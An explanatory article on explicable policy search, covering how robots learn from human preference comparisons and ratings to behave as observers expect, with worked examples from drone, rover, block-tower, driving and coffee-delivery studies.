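# Explicable policy search from human preference feedback

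## What explicable behaviour is and how comparisons teach a reward

Explicable policy search is a method for training robots and other automatic agents to do their tasks in ways that the people watching them expect. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours whichever behaviour collects the most reward, however odd it looks to people. But people who work beside a machine form expectations of it, and they may stop trusting it if it keeps acting against those expectations. However, their expectations can come from a misunderstanding of the task.

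*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) introduces the problem with a drone flying to a destination. On calm days it flies almost straight there, and an observer on the ground has come to expect this. Then a heavy wind that the observer does not know about makes the usual flight impossible, and the drone can take either a smooth curve or a zigzag. The curve is more efficient because it needs fewer sharp turns, but the zigzag is closer to the flight the observer expects, so she will probably find it less surprising. The example is hypothetical, and another observer might find the sharp turns stranger than the curve, which is a good reason to ask people what they expect instead of guessing.

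Explicability is the degree to which an agent's behaviour matches what a human observer expects of it. It differs from quality, because the zigzag flight is more explicable even though it is worse.

### Two models of one task

Gong and Zhang describe the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a task that unfolds step by step. It consists of a set of states (for the drone, its possible positions and speeds), a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and the two parts most important here, the domain dynamics and the reward function. The domain dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, including the effects of wind. The reward function, r(s, a), assigns a number to each step, such as a large bonus for arriving or a small penalty for every moment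 in the air. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by π(a | s) and by T(s′ | s, a). The optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

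The agent's model combines the true dynamics with the engineered reward, the task reward that the designer wrote. The human observer's model combines the dynamics she believes to be true with the reward she would assign to the task. Gong and Zhang assume that the two models share everything else and that the observer knows the agent's goal.

| | Agent's model | Human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Domain dynamics | the true ones, which the agent learns by acting | those the observer believes in, hidden from the agent |
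| Reward | the engineered reward, known to the agent | the observer's own, hidden from the agent |
| Policy that follows | the optimal policy for the task | the expected policy |

The expected policy follows from the human's model just as the optimal policy follows from the agent's. The observer works out, at least roughly, the best way to act under her reward and her beliefs about the dynamics. If she assumes still air and wants a quick arrival, she expects a straight flight. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) starts from the same pair of decision models and adds a concern for safety.

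The mismatch can also concern the agent's body. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, describe a robot that avoids the direct route across a grid because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who does not have the arm in mind sees a pointless detour. The observer can be surprised even when the agent chooses no odd actions. Suppose the drone picks the heading she expects with probability 0.9 at each of two steps, and that the wind blows it off course one time in five, while she believes this happens one time in a hundred. The true probability that it picks the expected heading and is blown off course on both steps is (0.9 × 0.2)², about 3%. In her model it is (0.9 × 0.01)², which is 400 times smaller. All of the surprise comes from her biased belief, meaning a belief about the dynamics that departs systematically from the truth.

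Nobody solves a decision process exactly in their head, so the theory needs some allowance for imprecision. The usual one is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, write it for an observer who expects a behaviour τ of cost C(τ) with

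P(τ) ∝ exp(−β · C(τ)),

where β sets how strictly she expects the best. With β = 0.5, a route of cost 10 and a route of cost 12 get probabilities of 73% and 27%. With β = 5 the cheaper route is about 22,000 times as likely, and with β = 0 every route is equally likely. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use the same exponential form for robot arms. Their argument is that an observer who expects the most efficient motion would hardly be astonished by one that differs from it ever so slightly. They also draw on psychology, where studies suggest that people, infants included, read movements as efficient means to a goal.

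Because the probabilities must add up to one, the explicability of a route depends on what else the agent could have done. Adding five routes of cost 11 to the earlier example lowers the probability of the cost-12 route from 27% to about 8%. The gap in cost between it and the best route has not changed, but the agent has now passed over five more routes that were better. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people's surprise also depends on the alternatives, and report support for this from a user study.

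Noisy rationality is partly a finding and partly a convenient assumption. Gong and Zhang grant that it may describe people imperfectly because of their cognitive biases, but defend it as common practice. Specifying the cost is a larger problem. For an arm reaching across a table, "shorter is better" may be a fair guess at what everyone expects. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that tasks with many different steps have no such simple rule, because people's expectations vary widely. For these tasks, the expectations have to come from the people themselves.

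Some related terms are easy to confuse with explicability. Legible behaviour reveals which goal the agent is pursuing, as when the robot hand in Dragan and Srinivasa's example bends away from a red object to show that it will grasp the green one. Explicable behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, which in this example is a straight reach. Persiani and Hellström (2026) note in *The Mirror Agent Model* that planning research uses "interpretable" for behaviour that an onlooker can make sense of, while machine learning uses it for a mechanism that an expert can inspect. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, take the machine-learning sense and use comparisons to train policies in the form of decision trees, which a person can read line by line but whose behaviour might still surprise her. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues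 (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply "explicable" to reward functions that are informative enough to speed up learning and sparse enough to interpret easily, a definition that does not involve an observer's expectations.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The agent can learn the true dynamics by acting, but it cannot learn what the observer believes that way. She could not realistically write down a probability for every state and action, but she can easily say which of two short pieces of behaviour she finds more expected, so explicable policy search asks her to make such comparisons. The technique for turning her answers into a reward comes from work with a different aim, teaching agents tasks for which nobody can write a suitable reward function. Learning from rankings is an older idea, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and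 DeepMind applied it to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and Gong and Zhang adapt their version.

In that version a rater watches two segments, short stretches of behaviour lasting one to two seconds, and marks one as better, declares a tie, or answers that she cannot tell, in which case the pair drops out of the data. Meanwhile a neural network assigns a predicted reward to every step. What connects the network's numbers to the rater's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of predicted reward over the two segments, then

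P(rater chooses segment 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The probability depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂. It is 50% when the two sums are equal and approaches 100% for the option with the larger sum as the gap widens, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. This is the same noisy rationality as before, applied to the rater's answers.

Training adjusts the network until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

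loss = −Σ [μ₁ · log P(segment 1 chosen) + μ₂ · log P(segment 2 chosen)],

where μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the rater chose segment 1, the reverse if she chose segment 2, and both are one half for a tie.

Suppose the network assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 to the three steps of one segment, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to those of another. The sums are 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted probability that the rater picks the first segment is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If she picks the first, the loss for this comparison is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If she picks the second, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training raises the second segment's rewards and lowers the first's. The comparison does not show which of the three steps determined her choice. The network can learn that only from many other comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

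Christiano and colleagues make two practical corrections to the formula. First, a tired rater sometimes presses the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious, and with a gap of 10 between the sums, one slip adds about 10 to the loss. They therefore assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every choice's predicted probability at 5% or more and limits the loss from a slip to 3. Second, they rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread, because adding the same amount to every step's reward changes no comparison between segments of equal length, so the answers don't determine the zero point.

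The whole procedure runs as a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves that policy against the predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments from this recent behaviour and sends them to the rater.
3. The network fits its predicted reward to all the answers so far, and the agent goes on training with the new version.

Christiano and colleagues choose the pairs by training several networks on different samples of the answers and asking about the segments for which the networks' predictions differ most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

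Continuing to collect comparisons during training matters more, because as the agent improves it reaches situations that no rater has judged, where the predicted reward is unreliable. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. When they spread the comparisons throughout training, the method taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

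### "Better" and "more expected"

Christiano and colleagues told their raters to pick the clip in which "better things happen". In explicable policy search, raters pick the more expected clip instead. Gong and Zhang use the same formula and loss, but the reward they fit, which they call a surrogate reward, represents how expected a step is.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a lottery ticket to separate two senses of "better". The same example shows how asking a rater which segment is better differs from asking which is more expected. In one segment an agent buys a ticket and wins; in the other it buys a ticket and loses. Winning is better, but losing is more expected. Since the agent does the same thing in both segments, the rater's answer about which is more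 expected can only reflect her beliefs about lotteries, and so about the domain dynamics. The Bradley-Terry model has a natural reading in this case. The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum over steps, which is the form the formula requires. If a segment's score is the logarithm of the probability the rater assigns it, and she thinks that one ticket in a thousand wins, the formula predicts that she will choose the losing segment 999 times in 1,000.

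A reward fitted to expectation comparisons is therefore a poor substitute for a task reward. An agent that maximised it alone would settle for whatever people find normal, including lost tickets, so explicable policy search keeps the engineered reward and adds the weighted surrogate to it.

The distinction depends on raters answering the question they are asked, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. The word "better" is ambiguous. It can refer to the summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, which measures how well things turned out during the segment, or to regret, which measures how much worse each action was than the best one available at that moment. Judged by regret, buying the ticket was a mistake whether or not it won. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of simple grid games and then collected their comparisons. People with no training in either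 standard gave answers that fitted regret better than summed reward, although summed reward is the more common assumption in the field.

The researchers then changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path people preferred, shifted the answers towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret, perhaps because people were already leaning that way. Wording therefore has some influence, but a designer cannot rely on it to produce the intended reading. None of the questions in these experiments was about what people expected, so the experiments don't show how well raters can set their wishes aside when asked what they expect.

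The founding study of explicable policy search also does not fully separate what people expect from what they prefer. Gong and Zhang define the feedback as a choice of the more expected segment, and they generated it that way for their simulated tasks. But according to their appendix, participants in the experiment with human raters and a simulated car chose the behaviour they preferred from each pair. Some of those answers may therefore record how people wanted the car to drive rather than how they expected it to.

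## Robot plans scored by people, the first learned measures of explicability

Explicable policy search grew out of earlier work on robots that plan instead of learning by trial and error. A planner is a program that uses a written model of the task, which lists the possible actions and gives each one's preconditions (what must be true before the robot can take it), effects and cost. It searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, normally one with a low total cost. Two studies led from Arizona State University added a learned estimate of how explicable a plan would look. In both, people judged the steps of single plans rather than comparing pairs of plans.

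Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), look for the plan π with the smallest value of

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H),

where π_H is the plan that the person watching expects, dist measures how far apart the two plans are, and α sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to look more expected. The cost is easy to compute. The distance is not, because π_H follows from the human's model, which is hidden. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave out the expected plan and learn directly how people judge the steps of the robot's plan.

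### Labelling the steps

Their method rests on an idea from psychology, that people understand a string of actions by the task it seems to serve, such as picking up a cup. A rater goes through the plan one step at a time, without seeing what comes later, and labels each action with the task or tasks it seems to serve, chosen from a fixed list. If she cannot connect an action with any task, she leaves its label empty. The explicability score is the share of actions that have a label:

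score = (actions with at least one task label) / (all actions).

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a rover on a grid that has to fill a storage area and observe two marked places. The tasks on the list are "collect", "store" and "observe". The rover drives to a resource and loads it, and the rater labels both steps "collect". She then expects it to head for the nearby storage area, but it drives toward one of the marked places instead, so she labels that step "observe". Then the rover drives straight back for no reason she can see, and she leaves the label empty. After four steps the score is 3/4.

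This measure is lenient, since the third move counted in full even though it went against her expectation. The mismatch affects only a separate score for predictability, for which the rater also names the task she expects next. (*Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a 2024 book on the same line of research, defines predictability differently, as leaving the observer few possible continuations of the plan.) Because the explicability score is a ratio, a planner might raise it by padding the plan with steps that are easy to label. Zhang and colleagues think this would probably have a limited effect, because a label depends on the context and people would not keep finding a purpose for redundant steps.

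To score new plans without asking anyone, the researchers train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence at once. If x_i stands for the features of step i (the action's name and the facts that are true after it) and y_i for its label, the probability of a sequence of labels is

P(y | x) = (1/Z) · ∏ Φ(y_{i−1}, y_i, x_i).

Each factor Φ is a positive number that measures how well a label fits the step and the label before it, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible label sequences add up to one. Training fits the factors to the raters' labels. "Store" might get a large factor when the rover moves towards the storage area with a resource on board, and a larger one if the previous step was also "store". The chain connects only neighbouring labels, so it is poor at tracking history, such as where the rover was two moves ago. A 2015 draft of the paper also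 proposes features for the smoothness of the robot's motion and its distance from people, but the published version leaves motion features to future work.

The simplest use of the trained model is to score a set of plans of acceptable cost and pick the best. The researchers also use it to guide the search. At each point, the planner adds a quick outline of the remaining steps to the steps taken so far. The conditional random field labels the combined sequence, and the planner uses the resulting score and its estimate of the remaining cost to decide where to search next. Because the outline may not be a workable plan, the model receives only the names of the actions in it, not the states they would lead to.

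### A wandering rover and a tower of blocks

In the rover test, a program supplied the labels in place of people. The rover moved on a 4 × 4 grid, and the researchers made it wander by giving it hidden destinations outside its public goal. The program left an action unlabelled if the action's purpose was unclear or it brought the rover no closer to finishing the public goal.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 plans with one to three hidden destinations and tested it on 100 with up to six. The predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, so a plan with a true score of 0.6 could get anything from 0.3 to 0.9. But choosing between plans requires only a rough ranking. When a model trained on 1,900 plans picked the most explicable of 20 candidates, its choices were significantly better than random ones at nearly every level of wandering, though not at the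 lowest. The planner that used the learned scores during its search also produced more explicable plans than the ordinary one. In the version guided by predictability, plans averaged 24.6 steps instead of 23.1 over six trials.

The second test used a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and others light, and only the robot could tell them apart. Lifting a heavy block took more effort, so the robot sometimes moved several light blocks where an observer would have expected it to move one. The training set consisted of hand-labelled plans for 23 towers, all three blocks high. The researchers expanded it to about 15,000 samples by swapping the names of the blocks. These copies trained the model to ignore block names but added no information about how people judge plans.

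For eight new problems, with towers of three to five blocks, the researchers filmed the robot carrying out the cost-optimal plan and the plan chosen with the learned score. Thirteen people recruited on campus labelled the steps in both videos and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10. The plans chosen with the learned score had an average explicability score of 0.98 and an average rating of 9.65, compared with 0.78 and 6.92 for the cost-optimal plans. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001).

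It is impressive that 23 plans were enough and that the model worked on towers taller than any it was trained on. However, the researchers chose test problems in which plans were likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller for towers in general. Because "building tower" was the only task on the list, people labelling the plans had only a yes-or-no choice for each step. The experiment therefore supports the score, but it hardly tests the idea that people understand plans by sorting actions into different tasks.

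### Distance from the expected plan

The other study, *Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016), still uses the expected plan. It gives the robot a copy of the human's model, works out which plans she would expect, and measures how far the robot's own plan is from them. A short later version, *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues, 2019), points out that the robot cannot simply carry out the expected plan, because it may be impossible for the robot or far too inefficient.

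They illustrate the measurement with a robot in a maze, which has to get from cell (1, 1) to cell (5, 4) and can move diagonally. An observer expects the short route through (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Some cells have glass floors, which the robot can cross only with special sensors at a higher cost, so it goes through (2, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 4). The researchers compare the two plans with three existing distances, each of which runs from 0 for identical plans to 1 for plans with nothing in common:

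| Distance | Definition | Value for the two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 − (actions in both plans) / (actions in either plan) | 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 |
| Causal link | the same formula, applied to pairs of actions in which the first makes the second possible | 1 − 1/7 = 6/7 |
| State sequence | the average difference between the states at matching positions, counting 1 for every position that only the longer plan has | (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 4/5 |

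The expected plan has four actions and the robot's has six. They share the first move and the last two, so the two plans contain seven different actions between them. Order does not affect this distance, but it does affect the distance between state sequences. Both routes pass through (4, 4), but this does not count as a match because one reaches it on the third move and the other on the fifth. When states consist of many facts, the difference between two states is the share of facts they do not have in common.

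If several plans are optimal under the observer's model, the measure compares the robot's plan with the nearest one. Only these optimal plans count as expected, so the measure does not account for noisy rationality. It also leaves out how many other reasonable plans the robot passed over, although Sreedharan and colleagues found that people's surprise depends on such alternatives.

The researchers use human ratings to estimate how much each distance matters to people. Raters mark every action in a plan as explicable (1) or not (0), and the plan's score is the average of these marks. A regression model then learns to predict this score from the three distances. The researchers call the fitted function the explicability distance, although a higher value means a more explicable plan.

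The prediction guides a procedure called reconciliation search. A plan's score can fall as well as rise as the plan grows. Suppose a car moves into the left lane in three steps and only then turns on its left indicator. The score drops from 1 to 3/4 because only three of the four steps make sense. A plan that looks best halfway may therefore end badly, and the first complete plan found need not be the most explicable. Reconciliation search follows the most promising partial plans first, but keeps looking for better plans after it finds a solution. It considers only plans without loops and below a maximum cost. The cost limit doesn't restrict how dangerous a plan can be, and Hanni and colleagues later added safety limits for this purpose.

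### A simulated car and a delivery robot

The researchers generated 40 plans for a simulated car across 16 driving problems, such as changing lanes or crossing at a four-way stop. Twenty licensed drivers judged about eight plans each, which gave 159 samples. The drivers also answered eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave, and the person modelling the task built the human's model from the answers that had a clear majority. For example, all 20 said the car must signal before changing lanes, and 16 said it should otherwise keep to the centre of its lane.

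A model built this way can contain errors. In the published tally for the question about four-way stops, 15 drivers chose a car that always waits for the intersection to clear. According to the text, the modeller used the other answer, a car that goes when its turn comes. Either the tally or the text must be wrong. If it is the text, the model's "expected" plans at stop signs were not what most of these drivers expected.

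A linear regression explained only 50% of the variation in the drivers' scores. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture more complicated relationships, explained 90%. Kulkarni and colleagues report the 90% as a measure of fit, and with only 40 different plans, a random forest may fit the data much better than it predicts new scores. Stronger evidence comes from 13 new problems, on which ten people scored the plans from reconciliation search above the lowest-cost plans every time. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven of these problems and the same cost in the other six, where an ordinary planner could have found it but had no criterion for preferring it.

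The second domain was a Fetch robot, a one-armed wheeled robot, that delivered parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. Its optimal plan was to carry a device and a drink together, while the explicable plan made separate trips. This time an expert supplied the human's model directly. Two people judged each plan, which gave 40 training samples, and the random forest explained 75% of the variation. On eight new problems, nine people again gave the explicable plans higher scores, although none of these plans was optimal. Some of the optimal plans stacked cups on top of devices and got the lowest scores.

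These low scores may reflect more than expectations. A drink that tips over can ruin the electronics, which is why the expert gave risky actions a higher cost in the human's model. Someone who marks such a step as inexplicable may well mean that it is a bad idea. This observer's concern is also reasonable, unlike that of the observer in the maze, who didn't know about the glass floors.

### From plans to policies

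Both methods assume a deterministic world, in which every action has exactly one outcome. A plan therefore determines everything that will happen, and its score applies to whatever people will see. A learning agent in a noisy world instead has a policy, which produces different trajectories on different runs. If each of ten steps turns out as intended with probability 0.9, all ten do so only about 35% of the time, so a score for the intended sequence is a poor guide to most runs. Comparing two plans also ignores the observer's beliefs about chance. As with the drone in the wind, those beliefs can lead to surprise even when the agent chooses the actions she expects. Gong and Zhang therefore replaced the distance between plans with a divergence between two probability distributions over trajectories.

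The assumption of discrete actions causes a different problem. The action distance treats turning a steering wheel by 3.0 degrees and turning it by 3.1 degrees as two unrelated actions, so almost any two continuous trajectories would be at the maximum distance, however similar they looked. Rounding helps only up to a point, because coarse rounding can hide the difference between a smooth turn and a jerky one, while fine rounding brings back the original problem. Both planners also list the possible next steps, which they cannot do when there are infinitely many. The labelling model could take in continuous features such as speed, but raters would still need the motion divided into separate actions before they could label it.

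The assumption that the human model is known is the hardest to justify. Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, calls it a strong assumption and notes that such a model is difficult to obtain in most cases. Eight questions were enough to produce rules about indicators and stop signs, but in a noisy world the designer would also need to know how likely the observer thinks each outcome is in every situation. Zhang and colleagues avoid assuming a known human model by learning from labels, but their planner still needs a correct model of the robot's own actions, which a reinforcement learning agent lacks when it starts to learn.

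## A coffee-carrying robot rated by people who misjudge it

People rate a robot by what they want and by what they think it can do. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that slips on hardwood and can get stuck there, so it should stay out of a living room with a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for leaving the living room dirty. A program that assumes she knows the robot's limits then infers that she wants it to drive onto the hardwood.

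Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL (short for "generalized reward learning"), estimates a person's reward and her biased belief together from her ratings. It needs only the robot's true dynamics and a set of rated runs, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues had to supply the human's model by hand. GeReL is two years older than explicable policy search and aims to make the robot do what the person really wants rather than what she expects. But both methods depend on the expected policy. Gong and Zhang assume that a person compares each run with the policy she expects and rates it highly if it comes close.

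### From ratings to a reward and a belief

GeReL represents the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, such as whether the robot is wet. The weights, w, express how much the person cares about each feature. Θ stands for her belief about the domain dynamics. From w and Θ a program can compute her expected policy π̃, assuming noisy rationality. The predicted rating for a run of n steps is

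rating = γ_max · [π̃(a₁ | s₁) · π̃(a₂ | s₂) · … · π̃(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n),

where γ_max is the highest rating on the scale and the rest is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the robot's actions. On a 10-point scale, a run whose three actions had probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 gets a rating of about 4.3. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, it gets about 8.7.

The root prevents long runs from getting low ratings merely because they are long. If twenty actions each have a probability of 0.9, the product is only 0.12, but the rating is still 9. A single very unexpected action still lowers the rating a lot. If nine actions have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.01, the rating is 5.7, while an ordinary average would give 8.1.

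Real raters may not behave like this. If two actions are equally good, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so a robot that faced such a choice at every step could score at most 5 out of 10 for a faultless run. The formula also reflects the person's belief only through the actions she expects. If the robot does what she expects but the result is one she thought almost impossible, that surprise does not by itself lower the rating, although explicable policy search takes such surprises into account.

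The harder part is to work backwards from the ratings. Bayes' rule says how probable each combination of w and Θ is once the ratings are in, but an exact calculation would mean solving the task for every possible combination. Variational inference avoids this by choosing a simple, adjustable distribution q and fitting it to the exact one as closely as possible. For the weights, GeReL uses a normal distribution with a fixed spread and an adjustable mean. For the beliefs, it uses Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution with the parameters 8 and 2 for "no spill" and "spill" has an average spill probability of 20%. The parameters 80 and 20 give the same average with much less uncertainty. The fitting proceeds as follows:

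1. The program draws a number of guesses from the current distributions. Each guess contains a full set of weights and believed probabilities.
2. For each guess, it computes the expected policy and the rating that every run should have received.
3. It scores the guess by how close these ratings are to the real ones, allowing for some random noise, and by how plausible the guess was under the prior, the assumptions made before any ratings came in.
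4. It shifts the distributions towards the guesses that scored well and starts again, until the distributions settle.

These steps increase a quantity called the evidence lower bound,

L(q) = E[log p(ratings, runs, w, Θ)] − E[log q(w, Θ)],

where E stands for the average over guesses drawn from q. The first term is high when the guesses explain the ratings and agree with the prior. The second stops q from shrinking to a single guess. Because the guesses are random, the direction of the shift varies from round to round, and Gong and Zhang reduce this variation with a correction that averages out to zero.

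### Reversed controls on a grid

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a 7 × 7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. A program supplied the ratings by simulating a person who misunderstood the robot's actions. In one version, the simulated person believed that "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. In the other, the person had all four directions mixed up and believed, for example, that "up" moved the robot left.

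The researchers compared GeReL with three other methods. One was GeReL itself with the belief fixed at the true dynamics. Another was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method that infers a reward from a person's own demonstrations, assuming that she is noisily rational and, in this test, that she knows the true dynamics. The last was a version of SERD, short for "simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics", which Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, developed for learning from demonstrations and which Gong and Zhang adapted to ratings. Lower numbers are better in every column:

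| Method | Reward error, reversed | Belief error, reversed | Policy error, reversed | Reward error, mixed up | Belief error, mixed up | Policy error, mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 12.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| SERD, adapted | 16.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 17.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GeReL, belief assumed correct | 26.72 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 23.96 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Maximum-entropy method | 23.32 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 28.02 | 0.91 | 1.55 |

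The reward and belief errors are distances from the true values, and the policy error measures how far the estimated expected policy diverges from the real one. The last two methods have the same belief errors because both use the true dynamics.

These two methods learned roughly the opposite of the true reward. A rater who wants the robot at the top of the grid, but thinks "down" moves it up, expects it to choose "down" repeatedly. She therefore gives high ratings to runs with many "down" actions, which actually take the robot to the bottom. A program built on the assumption that she knows the controls then learns a reward for being at the bottom.

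SERD found the right pattern of rewards but made the differences between them too small. Herman and colleagues designed it for cases with few demonstrations, where an expert's choices can reveal something about unobserved dynamics. If the expert takes the long way around a forest, for instance, the forest is probably hard to cross. Their model allows the expert's belief about the dynamics to be wrong, but in their test they assumed it was correct.

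Gong and Zhang blame SERD's larger errors on how it calculates a state's value. It takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the action values, while the usual calculation takes only the highest. Suppose the two actions in one state are worth 2 and 1, and those in another are worth 1 and 1. The usual state values are 2 and 1, but SERD's are 2.31 and 1.69, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.62.

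With reversed controls, GeReL's reward error is less than half that of the version with a fixed belief, but it is not small. If it covers all 49 cells, it is about 1.7 per cell, where the reward and the penalty have weights of 5 and −5. The test also favored GeReL because the simulated ratings followed its assumptions about raters. A real person who saw the robot move down whenever it was supposed to move up would probably notice her mistake after a few steps.

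### The umbrella and the coffee

For the test with people, Gong and Zhang used a standard planning problem in which a robot buys coffee at a café and delivers it to someone's office. If it is raining, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but using an umbrella while carrying the coffee may make it spill. One group of people saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a wheeled one. Both robots did the same things, and the researchers set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill the coffee.

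The researchers recruited 20 people for each group on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One of the runs consisted of random actions and should have received the lowest rating. The researchers removed everyone who did not rate it lowest or who finished in under three minutes, which left 12 people in each group. Participants saw eight demonstrations according to Gong's dissertation and seven according to the conference paper, and the random run may explain the difference. The researchers kept the number low so that people would not learn too much about the robot's real abilities as they watched.

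Before seeing any demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. One asked how much more likely the robot was to spill the coffee while using an umbrella. The average answer was 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot (p = 0.047), the reverse of the true order. The other asked how much they cared about the robot getting wet. The average answer was 3.67 for the humanoid and 2.83 for the wheeled robot (p = 0.027). The robot's appearance therefore seems to have influenced both what people believed and what they wanted.

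The ratings were consistent with the answers to the questions. People who saw the humanoid gave low ratings when it went through the rain without an umbrella or took one on a sunny day. People who saw the wheeled robot gave fewer low ratings. When Gong and Zhang ran GeReL on each person's ratings, it generally estimated that people thought the humanoid was more likely to spill the coffee and cared more about the humanoid getting wet, which also matched the answers. When they fixed the belief at the true risk, the same method estimated that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet.

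A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a preference can be reversed like this. Suppose a spilled coffee carries a penalty of 10 points, and one person rates the humanoid equally with and without the umbrella. She must then consider getting the robot wet exactly as bad as the risk of a spill. If she thinks the humanoid spills the coffee 40% of the time, her penalty for a wet humanoid is 4 points. Another person is equally undecided about the wheeled robot and thinks it spills the coffee 20% of the time, so his penalty for a wet one is 2 points. Now suppose the humanoid actually spills the coffee 10% of the time and the wheeled robot 30%. A program that assumes both people know these rates infers a penalty of 1 point for a wet humanoid and 3 points for a wet wheeled robot.

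With only 12 people in each group, the evidence is weak. The average answers about spilling correspond to totals of 43 and 35 points, a difference in belief of 8 points, and one or two different answers could have pushed the p-value above 0.05. Neither p-value is below 0.025, the threshold under the usual correction for testing two questions. GeReL's success also rests on two comparisons between the groups, one for belief and one for concern about rain, and random guessing would get both directions right one time in four.

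There is now much better evidence that beliefs about the dynamics influence feedback. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports a randomised trial in which 211 people, mostly students, were asked to help plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. Some read that the ground was stable, others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf walk, so they couldn't correct their beliefs by watching it.

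People who read that the ground was stable thought slips less likely and gave feedback that favoured routes closer to the holes. Their measured beliefs accounted for about 0.59 standard deviations of the effect on feedback on maps with grass and 0.33 on maps with ice, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between three kinds of feedback: comparisons, corrections to a route, and obstacles that forced the elf to replan. The instructions also changed feedback in ways the measured beliefs did not explain, perhaps because some participants did what the text seemed to suggest.

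Beliefs about an agent's skill matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff, which is better for a perfect driver, and a longer road away from the edge, which is better for a driver that makes mistakes. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about an agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences. These experiments support the idea behind GeReL, but they don't test whether a program can separate what people want from what they believe.

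### Can wants and beliefs be separated?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what a person wants and how she reasons. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. An observer can at best learn her policy π = p(R), and has to infer p and R from it.

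Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into π. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. If someone would carry an umbrella no matter what she wanted, we can't learn what she wants by seeing her carry one.

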